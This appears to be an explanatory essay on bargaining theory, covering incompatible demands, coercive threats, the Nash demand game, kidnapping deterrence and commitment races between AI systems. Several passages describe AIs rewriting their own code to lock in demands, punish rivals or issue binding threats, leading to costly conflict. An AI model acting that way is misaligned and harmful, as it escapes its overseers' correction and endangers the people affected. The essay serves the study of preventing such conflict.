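# Incompatible demands and coercive threats as causes of conflict

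## What demand commitments and threat commitments are

Two or more parties bargain when each would gain from an agreement but they want different agreements. Examples include wage talks, treaty negotiations and the sale of a house, and the economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, even includes taking the right of way from a taxi. Bargaining can fail even when every party wants a deal. Some failures result from commitments, which are steps that bind a party to a future action so that it can no longer choose otherwise when the time comes. Two parties may bind themselves to claims that add up to more than there is to share. Or one party may bind itself to do harm unless it gets what it wants, and then have to do the harm when the other party refuses. The older theory drew its cases from house sales, strikes and wars, while a newer literature applies the same questions to AI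 systems that negotiate on people's behalf.

### A bargaining problem in numbers

A bargaining problem consists of a set of settlements that the parties could agree on and a disagreement outcome, which is what each side gets if they don't agree. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two states have $100 to divide. If they cannot agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100.

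The theory uses expected utility to compare a certain share with a gamble. Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the states value money dollar for dollar, war is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, so every division between 30/70 and 70/30 beats war for both. More generally, if the prize is scaled to 1, state A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *a* for A and *b* for the other side, then both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and it exists because fighting has costs.

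Moving from war to either an even split or a 65/35 split is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no feasible change can make one party better off without making another worse off, so every division of the full $100 is Pareto-optimal here. The two states can therefore agree that war is wasteful and still not know whether to settle at 65/35 or 35/65. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses this difference to distinguish bargaining problems from collective action problems, in which everyone favours the same Pareto-optimal outcome and only needs a way to reach it together. Schelling describes the same difficulty as a range with no natural stopping point, because at any point in it at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other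 side knows this.

### Binding oneself

Tactics may settle what logic leaves open in a bargain, and the tactic that most interested Schelling was voluntarily and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. By giving up the option to pay more without penalty, the buyer has pushed the price to his preferred end of the bargaining range.

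This works only if the commitment is credible, meaning the other party has good reason to believe it will hold. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes several ways to make a commitment credible, including using a mechanism that acts automatically, delegating to an agent who is less tempted to back down, and burning the bridges behind one's own army. AI systems might have other ways. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for research on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, mentions subagents that must follow auditable instructions, and it also counts changes to a system's own values as commitments.

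Few commitments are completely binding. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

### The two commitments side by side

A party makes a demand commitment when it commits to rejecting any settlement that gives it less than a stated share. It makes a threat commitment when it commits to harming another party unless that party makes a concession, even though carrying out the threat would leave both worse off.

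Two demands are incompatible when what there is to divide cannot satisfy both. Suppose Schelling's buyer and seller, who would both gain from any price between $16,000 and $20,000, bargain by letter in a culture where a signed vow binds absolutely. The buyer vows to pay no more than $16,000, but before his letter arrives, the seller signs a vow to take no less than $19,000, so no sale follows. Real negotiators can bind themselves less strictly. Union officials, for example, may stir up their members behind a $2 wage until the officials could not accept less and keep their posts. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, describes how a government can declare Jerusalem indivisible and bind itself with a referendum requirement, and points out that the other side can do the same.

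*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a threat. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob leaves, she pays nothing, but if he stays and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and his business suffers. Slantchev notes that a threat costs its maker only when it fails, whereas a promise costs its maker when it succeeds. Alice doesn't want to run the advertisements for their own sake, either before or after Bob decides. Her only reason to commit to running them is that a binding threat may get her the market for free.

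A simple test for a threat is whether the party would still do the same thing if it could not influence the other. Alice would not. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly describe a threat as an act in which the threatener would otherwise have no interest. By this test, what the buyer and seller do after the talks fail is not a threat. The buyer keeps his money and the seller keeps his house, as they would if they had never heard of each other, although refusing $17,000 because of a vow is an attempt at influence. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* draws a similar contrast between a fallback that is a party's real best response and one that it picks to drive down the other's payoff, knowing that the other will give in.

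The test also classifies some cases that sound like threats. Fearon's two states would each fight for an expected $30 rather than get nothing, whether or not the prospect of war influenced the other side. In Schelling's account, a country that says it will fight if attacked is only reporting its own incentives. Some cases are harder, such as a demand backed by a promise to punish anyone who rejects it.

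Demand commitments normally cause conflict only when both sides make them. If only the buyer had signed a vow, the seller would have sold at $16,000. The exception is a single demand so high that the other side prefers the disagreement outcome. If one of Fearon's states commits to $75, its rival is left with $25 and does better to fight. A threat commitment causes conflict when one side makes it and the other refuses to comply. Bob can bring on the advertisements just by disbelieving Alice, even if he has committed to nothing. His disbelief might have protected him if she had noticed it before she committed, but Schelling points out that it does no good once the committed threat has arrived.

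Demand commitments and threat commitments also cause harm for different reasons. When the letters cross, the buyer loses a house and the seller loses a sale, and neither loss is useful to anyone. Alice, however, chose advertisements because they hurt Bob, and if they stopped hurting him she would have to look for something else that did. The harm to Bob does not have to exceed the harm to her. A driver with a new car, for example, can threaten to crash it into an old one.

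Without the commitments, the two situations are quite different. If Alice makes no threat, she and Bob go on competing in the same market, and they need no agreement to stay at peace. If the buyer and seller make no vows, they still have to find a price, perhaps by ordinary haggling. A party can resolve never to threaten anybody, but it can avoid wanting a share only by taking whatever the other side offers.

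Both breakdowns go through a similar stage just before the damage. Schelling compares a threat that has failed to deter with a stalemate over prices. In each case, the commitment no longer serves any purpose, and both sides would gain from undoing it. But they may be unable to cooperate even on that, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes.

### Why sensible choices can end badly for everyone

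*Ex ante* means beforehand, given what a party knows when it chooses, and *ex post* means afterwards, when the result is known. In Fearon's example, the winner of the war ends up with $80 and the loser is down $20. Both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the $100 without fighting. War is inefficient ex post whenever it costs anything, and the puzzle is why parties who foresee this do not reach a bargain ex ante that avoids the cost.

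Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adapts Fearon's answer to AGIs, AI systems with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that all the parties like less than some other available outcome, and a rational party as one that maximizes its expected utility. Except in a few implausible edge cases, costly conflict between rational parties then has three causes: private information, inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination.

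A side has private information when it knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other side does not, and has reason to hide it. Slantchev imagines states A and B disputing a territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost it $2 billion, so it expects 0.65 × 10 − 2 = $4.5 billion from fighting. A does not know whether B is strong, with war costs of $1 billion, or weak, with costs of $4 billion, but believes there is a 30 percent chance that B is strong. A strong B expects to gain 0.35 × 10 − 1 = $2.5 billion from war, while a weak B expects to lose $0.5 billion.

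On these figures, A could offer B slightly more than $2.5 billion, which either kind of B would accept, and keep nearly $7.5 billion. If A demanded everything instead, a weak B would give in and a strong B would fight, so A would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4.5 = $8.35 billion. Demanding everything is therefore the better gamble for A, even though it has a 30% chance of starting a war that both sides had reason to avoid. A strong B would like to tell A that it is strong, but this wouldn't convince A because a weak B would say the same.

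Parties may fight because they cannot commit to peace, even if they know everything about each other. A country that expects its neighbour to overtake it may attack now. Both would prefer that the neighbour promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold the neighbour to that promise. Clifton's other example is a holy site that two countries cannot divide. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to give way unless an earlier commitment forced it to.

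Miscoordination is a failure in which each side acts sensibly given its beliefs about the other, but the actions do not fit together. The usual model is the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and each can swerve or keep going. Slantchev's lecture on credible commitments contains a crisis game of the same form. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. If one escalates alone, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5. Let *q* be the probability that the other side escalates. Escalating is then worth (1 − *q*) − 5*q* and holding back is worth −*q*, so escalating is better whenever *q* is below one in five. Two sides that each put *q* at one in ten will both escalate, each expecting a payoff of 0.4, and both will get −5. Both reasoned correctly from beliefs that were wrong, though those beliefs may have been fair on the evidence they had.

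Clifton classifies incompatible demands as a form of miscoordination. The buyer and the seller each signed a vow without knowing what the other had signed. Each had some reason not to wait, because a party that waits to see the other's demand gives up the chance to influence it.

Threats can end up being carried out because of miscoordination or private information. Suppose that Bob's departure is worth $400 to Alice. Threatening him then pays, on average, if she thinks the chance that he will give in is greater than one in five, because at one in five her expected gain (0.2 × $400) equals her expected loss (0.8 × $100). She may overestimate that chance because she doesn't know how much the market is worth to him, in which case the failure is one of information. She may instead know exactly what the market is worth to him but misjudge his policy, in which case the failure is one of coordination.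 For example, Bob may have resolved to refuse every threat because he expects this to deter people from threatening him, while Alice has already committed to her threat because she expects someone in his position to give in. Both expectations are plausible, but Bob refuses and Alice runs the advertisements.

If parties could prove their strength to each other and bind themselves to treaties, they could avoid much of the conflict caused by private information and inability to commit. Clifton thinks that advanced AI systems may become much better than humans at both. But a partial improvement could backfire, since more credible commitments might embolden parties to make more threats. Incompatible demands would still occur even if parties could prove their strength and commit perfectly, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what the others have committed to.

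## Two negotiators who each commit to 60 percent

Incompatible demands can cause conflict without threats or secrets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of it, but the other AI can't verify the lock until some time later. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either can verify what the other has done. The successors would then claim 120 percent of the resource between them, and neither would be able to accept less than its 60 percent.

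### The Nash demand game

The standard model of this situation is the Nash demand game, which the mathematician John Nash analysed in 1953. Two players each write down a claim without seeing the other's. If what there is to divide covers both claims, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise both get the disagreement outcome. Suppose that there are 100 units to divide, that a player may claim only 60 or 40, and that a collision gives each player a payoff of *d*. Alpha's payoff comes first in each cell:

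| | Beta claims 40 | Beta claims 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha claims 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Alpha claims 60** | 60, 40 | *d*, *d* |

A claim of 40 always fits, so it is worth 40 whatever Beta does. A claim of 60 is a gamble. If Alpha thinks that Beta will claim 60 with probability *q*, then claiming 60 is worth

60(1 − *q*) + *dq* = 60 − (60 − *d*)*q*

to Alpha, which is more than 40 when

*q* < 20/(60 − *d*).

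The 20 is the extra amount Alpha gets if the higher claim succeeds, and 60 − *d* is the difference between success and collision. If a collision leaves both sides with nothing, *d* is 0 and the higher claim is the better choice whenever *q* is below 1/3. If a collision starts a war that leaves each side 100 worse off than if it had got nothing, *d* is −100 and *q* has to be below 1/8. Milder collisions make the higher claim more tempting. At *d* = 30 it is the better choice for any *q* below 2/3, and once *d* reaches 40 it can't do worse than the lower claim.

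In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This game has two equilibria in which one player claims 60 and the other claims 40. The claims are compatible in both, but the players' positions are identical, so they have no basis for deciding who should take the smaller share. In the third equilibrium, both players choose randomly between the two claims, with the same probabilities. A player is willing to randomize only if both claims have the same expected payoff, so each must claim 60 with probability 20/(60 − *d*). The chance that both do so is the square of that number, which is 1/9 at *d* = 0 and 1/64 at *d* = −100.

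The worse collision is so much rarer that the pair loses less to it on average. A 1/9 chance of wasting 100 units is an expected loss of about 11 units, while a 1/64 chance of losing the 100 units and another 200 in damage is an expected loss of about 5. Each player still averages 40 units, because the more cautious players more often both claim 40 and leave 20 units unclaimed.

The figure of 1/64 also depends on both players estimating the probability correctly. If both underestimate it, both will claim 60 and certainly collide, like the two sides in Slantchev's crisis game.

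If players can claim any amount, every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 percent is an equilibrium, including 50/50 but also 60/40 and 27/73. Some models predict an even split. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, extra toughness always adds some risk of breakdown, and an even split is the only equilibrium.

People seem to find the even split too. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. In one version, both players named a binding minimum at the same time, and then one of them, the proposer, proposed a division. If the minimums clashed, the proposer got 2 euros and the other player, the responder, got nothing. Theory suggests that proposers who are even slightly unsure what the responder will do should not commit, and that responders should therefore commit to a minimum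 of 10 euros. Instead, players in both roles mostly committed to about half. In the late rounds these pairs lost almost no money, whereas pairs who could not commit at all still lost some to rejected offers. Simultaneous commitment therefore doesn't have to cause conflict if everyone has the same natural split in mind. But a euro is worth the same to both players, and many of the things that parties fight over have no such obvious midpoint.

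### From Schelling's letters to formal models

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) tells the story of two vows that cross in the mail, after first describing a simpler case in which vows bind absolutely, each party knows the other's true limit, and messages arrive at once. In that case, whoever makes a vow first wins and the other accepts what is left, so commitment determines how the gains are divided without wasting any of them. Stalemate occurs only when a party can bind itself before hearing that the other has already done so.

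Schelling observed that slow post may also favour a party known to be out of reach, because a vow cannot deter somebody who will not receive it in time. A party can even benefit from not understanding the ceremony by which the other side binds itself, provided the other side knows this and so realizes that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate. Negotiators often bind themselves through public statements, which make retreat embarrassing, so Schelling suggested that two parties who both fear a stalemate might agree to keep their talks secret.

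Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned these ideas into a formal model. As Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes it, two negotiators announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each negotiator either stands firm or backs down at a cost. Neither knows these costs when making its demand, and afterwards each learns only its own. In the simplest version, the cost is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, so each negotiator turns out to be either free to back down or stuck with its demand. If both are stuck, they get nothing.

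One might expect weak commitments to be fairly harmless, but in this model they make conflict unavoidable. If negotiators have only a small chance of getting stuck, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. The arithmetic is easiest in Dutta's own variant, in which both costs become public before anyone decides whether to back down. Suppose each side has a one in five chance of getting stuck, both plan to demand 50 out of 100, and Alpha considers demanding nearly everything instead:

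- With probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, Alpha is stuck and Beta is free. Beta concedes, and Alpha gets almost 100.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, both are stuck and get nothing.
- With probability 0.8, Alpha is free. At worst it accepts the 50 that Beta's demand leaves over.

Alpha expects about 16 + 40 = 56, which beats the 50 it would have got by demanding an even split. Beta has the same incentive. If both demand nearly everything, they will both get stuck 4 percent of the time. Compatible demands always break down in this way when the chance of getting stuck is below one half. Above one half, neither side gains by abandoning an even split, but Dutta shows that incompatible demands can still be an equilibrium, even when both sides will almost certainly get stuck and lose everything.

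Dutta's real-world example is a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. Both made incompatible demands before anyone could tell which side the public would support. Hazare then drew enormous crowds and could not have retreated without losing credibility with them. The government had less support to lose, and it backed down. If the public had split into two equally fervent camps, both sides might have been unable to back down.

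In *Disagreement and Authority*, the working paper that preceded their 2008 article, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) assume that commitments are irrevocable and that making one slightly lowers a negotiator's payoff. Both negotiators know the amount being divided, and each knows the other is rational. Under these assumptions, the only symmetric equilibrium has a high chance of disagreement, and in the only equilibria in which neither side randomizes, one side gets everything.

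The small cost of commitment rules out compromise. If Beta binds itself to 50, Alpha has no reason to pay to bind itself to the other 50, which it can get by staying flexible. But if Alpha stays flexible, Beta should have demanded everything. Each side therefore chooses between demanding everything and staying flexible. Suppose a commitment costs 1 and two flexible negotiators would split the 100 evenly. If the other side commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1 and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.98, so both sides commit at once about 96 percent of the time, and each ends up with an average payoff of 1. The lower the cost, the more often both commit. At a cost of 0.1, they do so more than 99 percent of the time.

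In the 2008 article, Ellingsen and Miettinen also let commitments fail at random. Both sides then demand everything, and talks break down whenever both commitments hold. If each commitment has a 70 percent chance of holding, that happens 49 percent of the time. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, explain that moderation fails here because, if everybody takes a compatible position, somebody can gain by demanding more and hoping that another party's commitment fails.

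These results depend on how a commitment can weaken. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the chance that a commitment holds does not depend on the size of the demand. Dutta also studies a version in which the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and each side sees these costs almost exactly. A larger demand then leaves the opponent with so little that it prefers to stand firm, which partly offsets the benefit of demanding more. If both sides face the same cost, there is no disagreement. The later *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) allows any number of rounds, with known costs of backing down that rise with the amount conceded. In every equilibrium, the parties reach a division that wastes nothing except time, and they agree without delay if they never follow a plan that both would rather replace.

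In larger groups, the voting rule also matters. Miettinen and Vanberg find that adding members worsens conflict under a unanimity rule, while requiring the consent of all but one removes it. They cite Turkey's public stand on the NATO applications of Finland and Sweden as a recent example of a member using its veto to back a commitment. When one member's consent isn't needed, the proposer can leave out whoever has committed to the largest share, so members compete to ask for less. Two parties can't avoid conflict this way because a bargain between them needs the consent of both. Alpha's and Beta's successors also can't negotiate another round or accept a penalty for backing down.

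### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AIs may be under pressure to commit before they have thought things through. A consequentialist, meaning an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences, will bind itself to a large demand if it expects others to give in. It will also give in to a binding demand that it already knows about, however outrageous, if it expects resisting to have worse consequences. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the others decide what to do.

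"Before" here refers to how much each agent had learned about the other when it committed, not to clock time. Two AIs could commit years apart and still be in the position of Schelling's letter writers if the second knew nothing about the first.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war. Both solutions are respectable standards of fairness. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

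The two standards agree when the parties are alike, but can differ when they are not. Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, each worth 1 to whoever can use it, and Beta can use only two-thirds of them. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, so each party gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same percentage of the most it could get. Alpha could get at most 100 and Beta 66⅔, so Alpha gets 60 and Beta gets 40, which is 60 percent of each maximum. If Alpha commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Beta to the Nash solution, they claim 110 units between them, even though neither asks for more than it considers fair.

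One objection is that advanced AIs would be too smart to make this mistake. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against careful thought. The agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing sooner, perhaps before it is wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among humans. The reply is that humans do fight, especially where no authority governs them, and that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code. Fear of retaliation or a bad reputation might also restrain some AIs less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but says the stakes justify much more work on it.

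The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents need not rush to commit. It accepts that an agent should commit before reading the other's commitment, but the agent can think as long as it likes before reading. Two superintelligent AIs would therefore have time to settle on demands near the middle. For small overlaps, the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. If both sides claim 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. Each side's final share *x* then satisfies *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), which gives 47. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it.

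The post's author later noticed a possibly fatal flaw. A sensible agent might add an exception to its policy and yield to any party that committed itself rigidly before that party could have known about the exception. This avoids some fights, and the exception can't have encouraged the commitment. But agents with this exception do yield to rigid commitments made early and in ignorance of it, so making one may be advantageous after all.

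### Three escapes that can fail

Even with plenty of time to think, an AI may not know what the other will demand. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni (2026) asks why that would still be a problem for very capable AIs. The analysis assumes that the AIs have overcome any private information about their strength, and that they bargain through programs that can read and respond to each other, which lets them make conditional commitments. DiGiovanni argues that three ways they might guarantee compatible demands can each fail. This means only that nothing guarantees compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or even rational.

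Beta might wait to see Alpha's program before committing to its own. Suppose Alpha has registered its program on a trusted server, where Beta can look up what it would demand and then choose a program that fits. If Beta looks, it probably means to adapt, so it will probably give in to a higher demand. Alpha therefore has an incentive to include a clause that demands more from anyone who looked before committing. If Alpha can't write such a clause, it could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Beta has looked.

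In the 60/40 game, suppose Alpha demands 60 from a party that has looked. Looking then gets Beta a guaranteed 40, the same as it would get by claiming 40 without looking. If Alpha instead demands 80 from such parties, looking gets Beta only 20, so it would do better to claim 40 without looking. Either way, being able to look doesn't improve Beta's options. Beta still has to choose between a safe 40 and a gamble on 60, and it will gamble if it thinks a collision is unlikely enough. Deciding not to look gives Beta the advantage that Schelling saw in being out of reach.

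To seek a high share while avoiding a clash, Beta could instead commit blind to a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if it would clash with Alpha's. The same difficulty recurs, because Alpha now has an incentive to demand more from programs that lower their demands in a clash.

How much this matters depends on whom Beta expects to meet. Suppose Beta can choose between a firm claim of 60 and a flexible program that claims 60 but drops to 40 in a clash. Against a stubborn counterpart, which always claims 60, the flexible program gets 40 and the firm one gets *d*. Against an opportunist, which claims 60 if the other program will back down and 40 otherwise, the flexible program gets 40 and the firm one gets 60. Both get 60 against a counterpart that always claims 40. Flexibility therefore gains Beta 40 − *d* against a stubborn program and loses it 20 against an opportunist.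 At *d* = 0, the firm claim is better if opportunists are more than twice as likely as stubborn programs. At *d* = −100, they have to be more than seven times as likely. A flexible program is useful when war would be terrible, but a party that expects mostly opportunists might reasonably go without it. Renegotiation programs are less vulnerable, because they change their behaviour only if the other side has not raised its demand to take advantage of them.

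**Relying on shared reasoning.** The last way to avoid the conflict uses acausal decision theories, on which an agent should consider what its choice implies about the choices of similar agents, as well as what it causes. If Alpha and Beta reason exactly alike, Alpha can treat its own decision as settling Beta's. Claiming 60 percent would mean that both claim 60, which is more than there is to divide, so Alpha would prefer to make a modest claim, and Beta would do the same.

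Two AIs that share a decision theory might still make incompatible demands, because they might differ in how they model the bargain, what evidence they notice, or which shortcuts they use when exact calculation is too hard. DiGiovanni adds that even AIs alike in all these respects might have different evidence when they commit.

Competition may not weed out all but one way of bargaining. In an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that how well a bargaining method works depends on the opponent, so AIs that developed among different opponents may end up with different methods. They may also face high-stakes bargains well before they are capable enough for their reasoning to have converged.

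Still, the resemblance doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose Alpha thinks Beta might mirror its choice and will otherwise claim 40. Claiming 60 then leads to a collision exactly when Beta mirrors it, so the thresholds are the same as before. A one in three chance of mirroring is enough to make Alpha give up the higher claim at *d* = 0, and one in eight is enough at *d* = −100. Shared reasoning could prevent many conflicts between AIs that have good evidence of being similar, but AIs built by different developers for different purposes may not have that evidence.

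Beta could behave this way without being proud or wanting to punish greed. DiGiovanni is wary of such explanations, and of the common idea that an agent like Beta "reasons as if it moves first", because they can lead to wrong predictions. Beta loses by responding to an offer only if its response gives Alpha a reason to demand more, and responding to some offers to make a possible conflict less destructive may not do that. Someone who took the idea of moving first literally might conclude that Beta would ignore all such offers, since responding means moving second.

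### Learning and similar minds

Each escape failed because of what Alpha and Beta might believe about each other. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each side correctly predicts what the other will do. DiGiovanni thinks this assumes too much, since the AIs have an incentive to commit before they learn enough to predict each other correctly.

One objection is that rational agents can learn from each other's past behaviour. Formal results support this, including those in Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 paper "Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium". DiGiovanni replies that each side has to predict the other's strategy in this particular bargain, and that the past may be a poor guide to it. Beta based its earlier choices on its beliefs about the agents it was then facing, and it has since revised those beliefs. The earlier bargains may also have had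 lower stakes, or courts and other authorities in the background. Reasonable observers could draw different conclusions from the same record about what Beta will do next.

This reply is strongest for a unique bargain with enormous stakes and weaker for AIs that negotiate with each other every day over similar things, because they would have plenty of relevant evidence. Participants in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment lost less money as the rounds went on, even though they met a new partner each time.

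Another objection is that an AI could predict its rational counterparts by examining its own reasoning. DiGiovanni finds it implausible that all rational agents are so alike, and expects them to form several clusters, able to predict accurately only within their own cluster. Even within a cluster, prediction might not be enough. If two identical AIs can claim only 60 or 40, and nothing links their random choices, the only equilibrium in which they behave identically is the one where both randomize. At *d* = 0, they would still both claim 60 one time in nine. To avoid this, they would also need a compromise that both recognize, such as 50/50.

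Some people object that real agents do behave as equilibrium models predict. DiGiovanni answers that humans routinely depart from these models, even in games far simpler than a contest between conditional programs. People also departed from the theory in the experiment with 12 euros, but they did so by asking for less than it predicted, and almost everyone reached a deal. Departures from equilibrium therefore don't necessarily lead to conflict. In an earlier post, DiGiovanni similarly expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than a harsh one. But some AIs may have values or expectations that make risking conflict look worthwhile, and two such AIs are enough for a conflict to occur.

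### Why disclosure and stronger commitments are not enough

Proving their strength to each other would not help the AIs here, because the 60/40 game has no private information. Both players know every number in the table and can still make incompatible demands.

Disclosing the commitments themselves is more promising, but the timing matters. A party that has already bound itself learns of the clash too late, and a party that expects a worse deal if it looks may choose not to. An outside authority could solve this by making the AIs register their programs one after the other and requiring the second AI to read the first one's program. This would restore Schelling's case, in which messages arrive instantly and commitments don't clash. Registering first would be worth an extra 20 units, though, so the AIs would have to settle who goes first. Even with disclosure, some risk of conflict can be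 unavoidable when parties observe each other's claims imperfectly, according to a 2023 result by Wolitzky that Miettinen and Vanberg mention.

In the variant of Crawford's model with public costs, making each side more likely to get stuck with its demand can remove the incentive to depart from an even split. Miettinen and Vanberg similarly find that bargaining under a unanimity rule has an efficient equilibrium only if commitments are reliable enough. But if the parties do make incompatible demands, reliable commitments make it more likely that neither can back down. Both are stuck 4 percent of the time when each has a 20 percent chance of getting stuck, and 81 percent of the time when each has a 90 percent chance.

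A more ambitious idea is for AIs to be updateless, meaning that they follow whatever policy would have looked best before they learned certain facts. An updateless agent doesn't have to rush into a commitment, because it can later work out what its earlier self should have committed to and do that. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* grants that this could prevent careless commitments. An AI that had overlooked a fair compromise could still adopt it later, as long as doing so didn't weaken its bargaining position.

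Knowledge of the other side's demand is different, because using it does weaken that position. Two updateless AIs would therefore each decide as if they did not know the other's demand, even if they did. They would be playing the 60/40 game again with their initial expectations, which might not match. If *d* is −100 and each initially thought there was less than a one in eight chance that the other would claim 60, both will claim 60.

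## Kidnappers and governments that refuse to pay ransom

A kidnapper sets out to create a harm so that somebody will pay to avoid it, whereas Alpha and Beta could collide without either wanting to hurt the other. The hostage is usually useful to the kidnapper only as a way to get a ransom, and the family or government that receives the demand would have been happier if the kidnapper had never appeared. Kidnapping for ransom is therefore close to a pure threat conflict. For half a century, some governments have tried the simplest remedy, refusing to pay.

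### When a threat is worth making

Suppose that a kidnapper gains *R* if the target pays. If the target refuses, the kidnapper carries out the threat and loses *c*, perhaps because harming the hostage brings a bigger manhunt and a longer sentence. A kidnapper who expects payment with probability *q* values the threat at

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

Making no threat is worth 0, so the threat pays only if *qR* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which is the same as

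*q* > *c*/(*R* + *c*).

With *R* = 100 and *c* = 20, the threshold is 20/120, or 1/6. The same formula gives Alice's threshold of one in five in the negative advertisements example, where *R* = 400 and *c* = 100. A target that pays one time in ten is not worth threatening, because the kidnapper's expected payoff is 10 − 18 = −8. The target doesn't have to refuse every time to deter the kidnapper, which is why some proposals have it refuse with a set probability.

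When the ransom is larger, a smaller chance of payment is enough to make a threat worthwhile. If the ransom is 1,000 instead of 100, a 2 percent chance is enough, so a rich target has to be almost certain to refuse in order to deter kidnappers. If carrying out the threat costs nothing, any chance of payment is enough.

Kidnapping also has costs that do not depend on the target's answer, such as guarding the hostage and risking arrest. If these total *k*, the threshold rises to (*c* + *k*)/(*R* + *c*), which is 50/120, or 5/12, when *k* = 30. By raising *k*, the police can deter some kidnappers even if every family pays. But some kidnappers gain from harming a hostage, for instance through publicity. If that gain is larger than *c* + *k*, kidnapping is worthwhile even when *q* is zero, and refusing to pay will not deter it. Such a kidnapper would harm the hostage without any hope of influencing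 the target, so the kidnapping is not a threat by the test given earlier.

The target has its own calculation to make. Suppose that paying costs it 100 and that losing the hostage is as bad for it as losing 500. The kidnapper's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Kidnapper makes a binding threat** | 100, −100 | −20, −500 |
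| **Kidnapper makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In one, the kidnapper threatens and the target pays. In the other, the target would refuse and the kidnapper leaves it alone. The Effective Altruism Foundation uses a game of the same form in its research agenda on conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems. It notes that the two sides may aim for different equilibria, as Alice and Bob did, and end up with the worst outcome for both.

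### Ellsberg on blackmail

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, by the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), treats blackmail and military deterrence as the same activity. In both, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept a refusal or punish it. Threats are inherently implausible, because punishing the victim usually harms the threatener too and may be irrational.

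Once the target has refused, the ransom is lost, and the kidnapper can either harm the hostage and lose 20 or do nothing and lose nothing. A kidnapper who cares only about the payoffs in this one encounter will do nothing, and a target who knows this will refuse. The Effective Altruism Foundation makes this point using subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each side's plan to be sensible at every stage the game might reach. By that standard, nobody carries out a threat in a one-off encounter, so targets should not believe such threats.

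A commitment avoids this problem, and so can reputation if a gang expects to take more hostages. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of payment is worth 1.2 to a kidnapper, because payment brings 100 and avoids a loss of 20. If killing one hostage raises the chance that the next target will pay from 30 to 50 percent, the gang loses 20 on this kidnapping but adds 24 to its expected gain from the next, so the killing is profitable even though it brings no ransom for that hostage.

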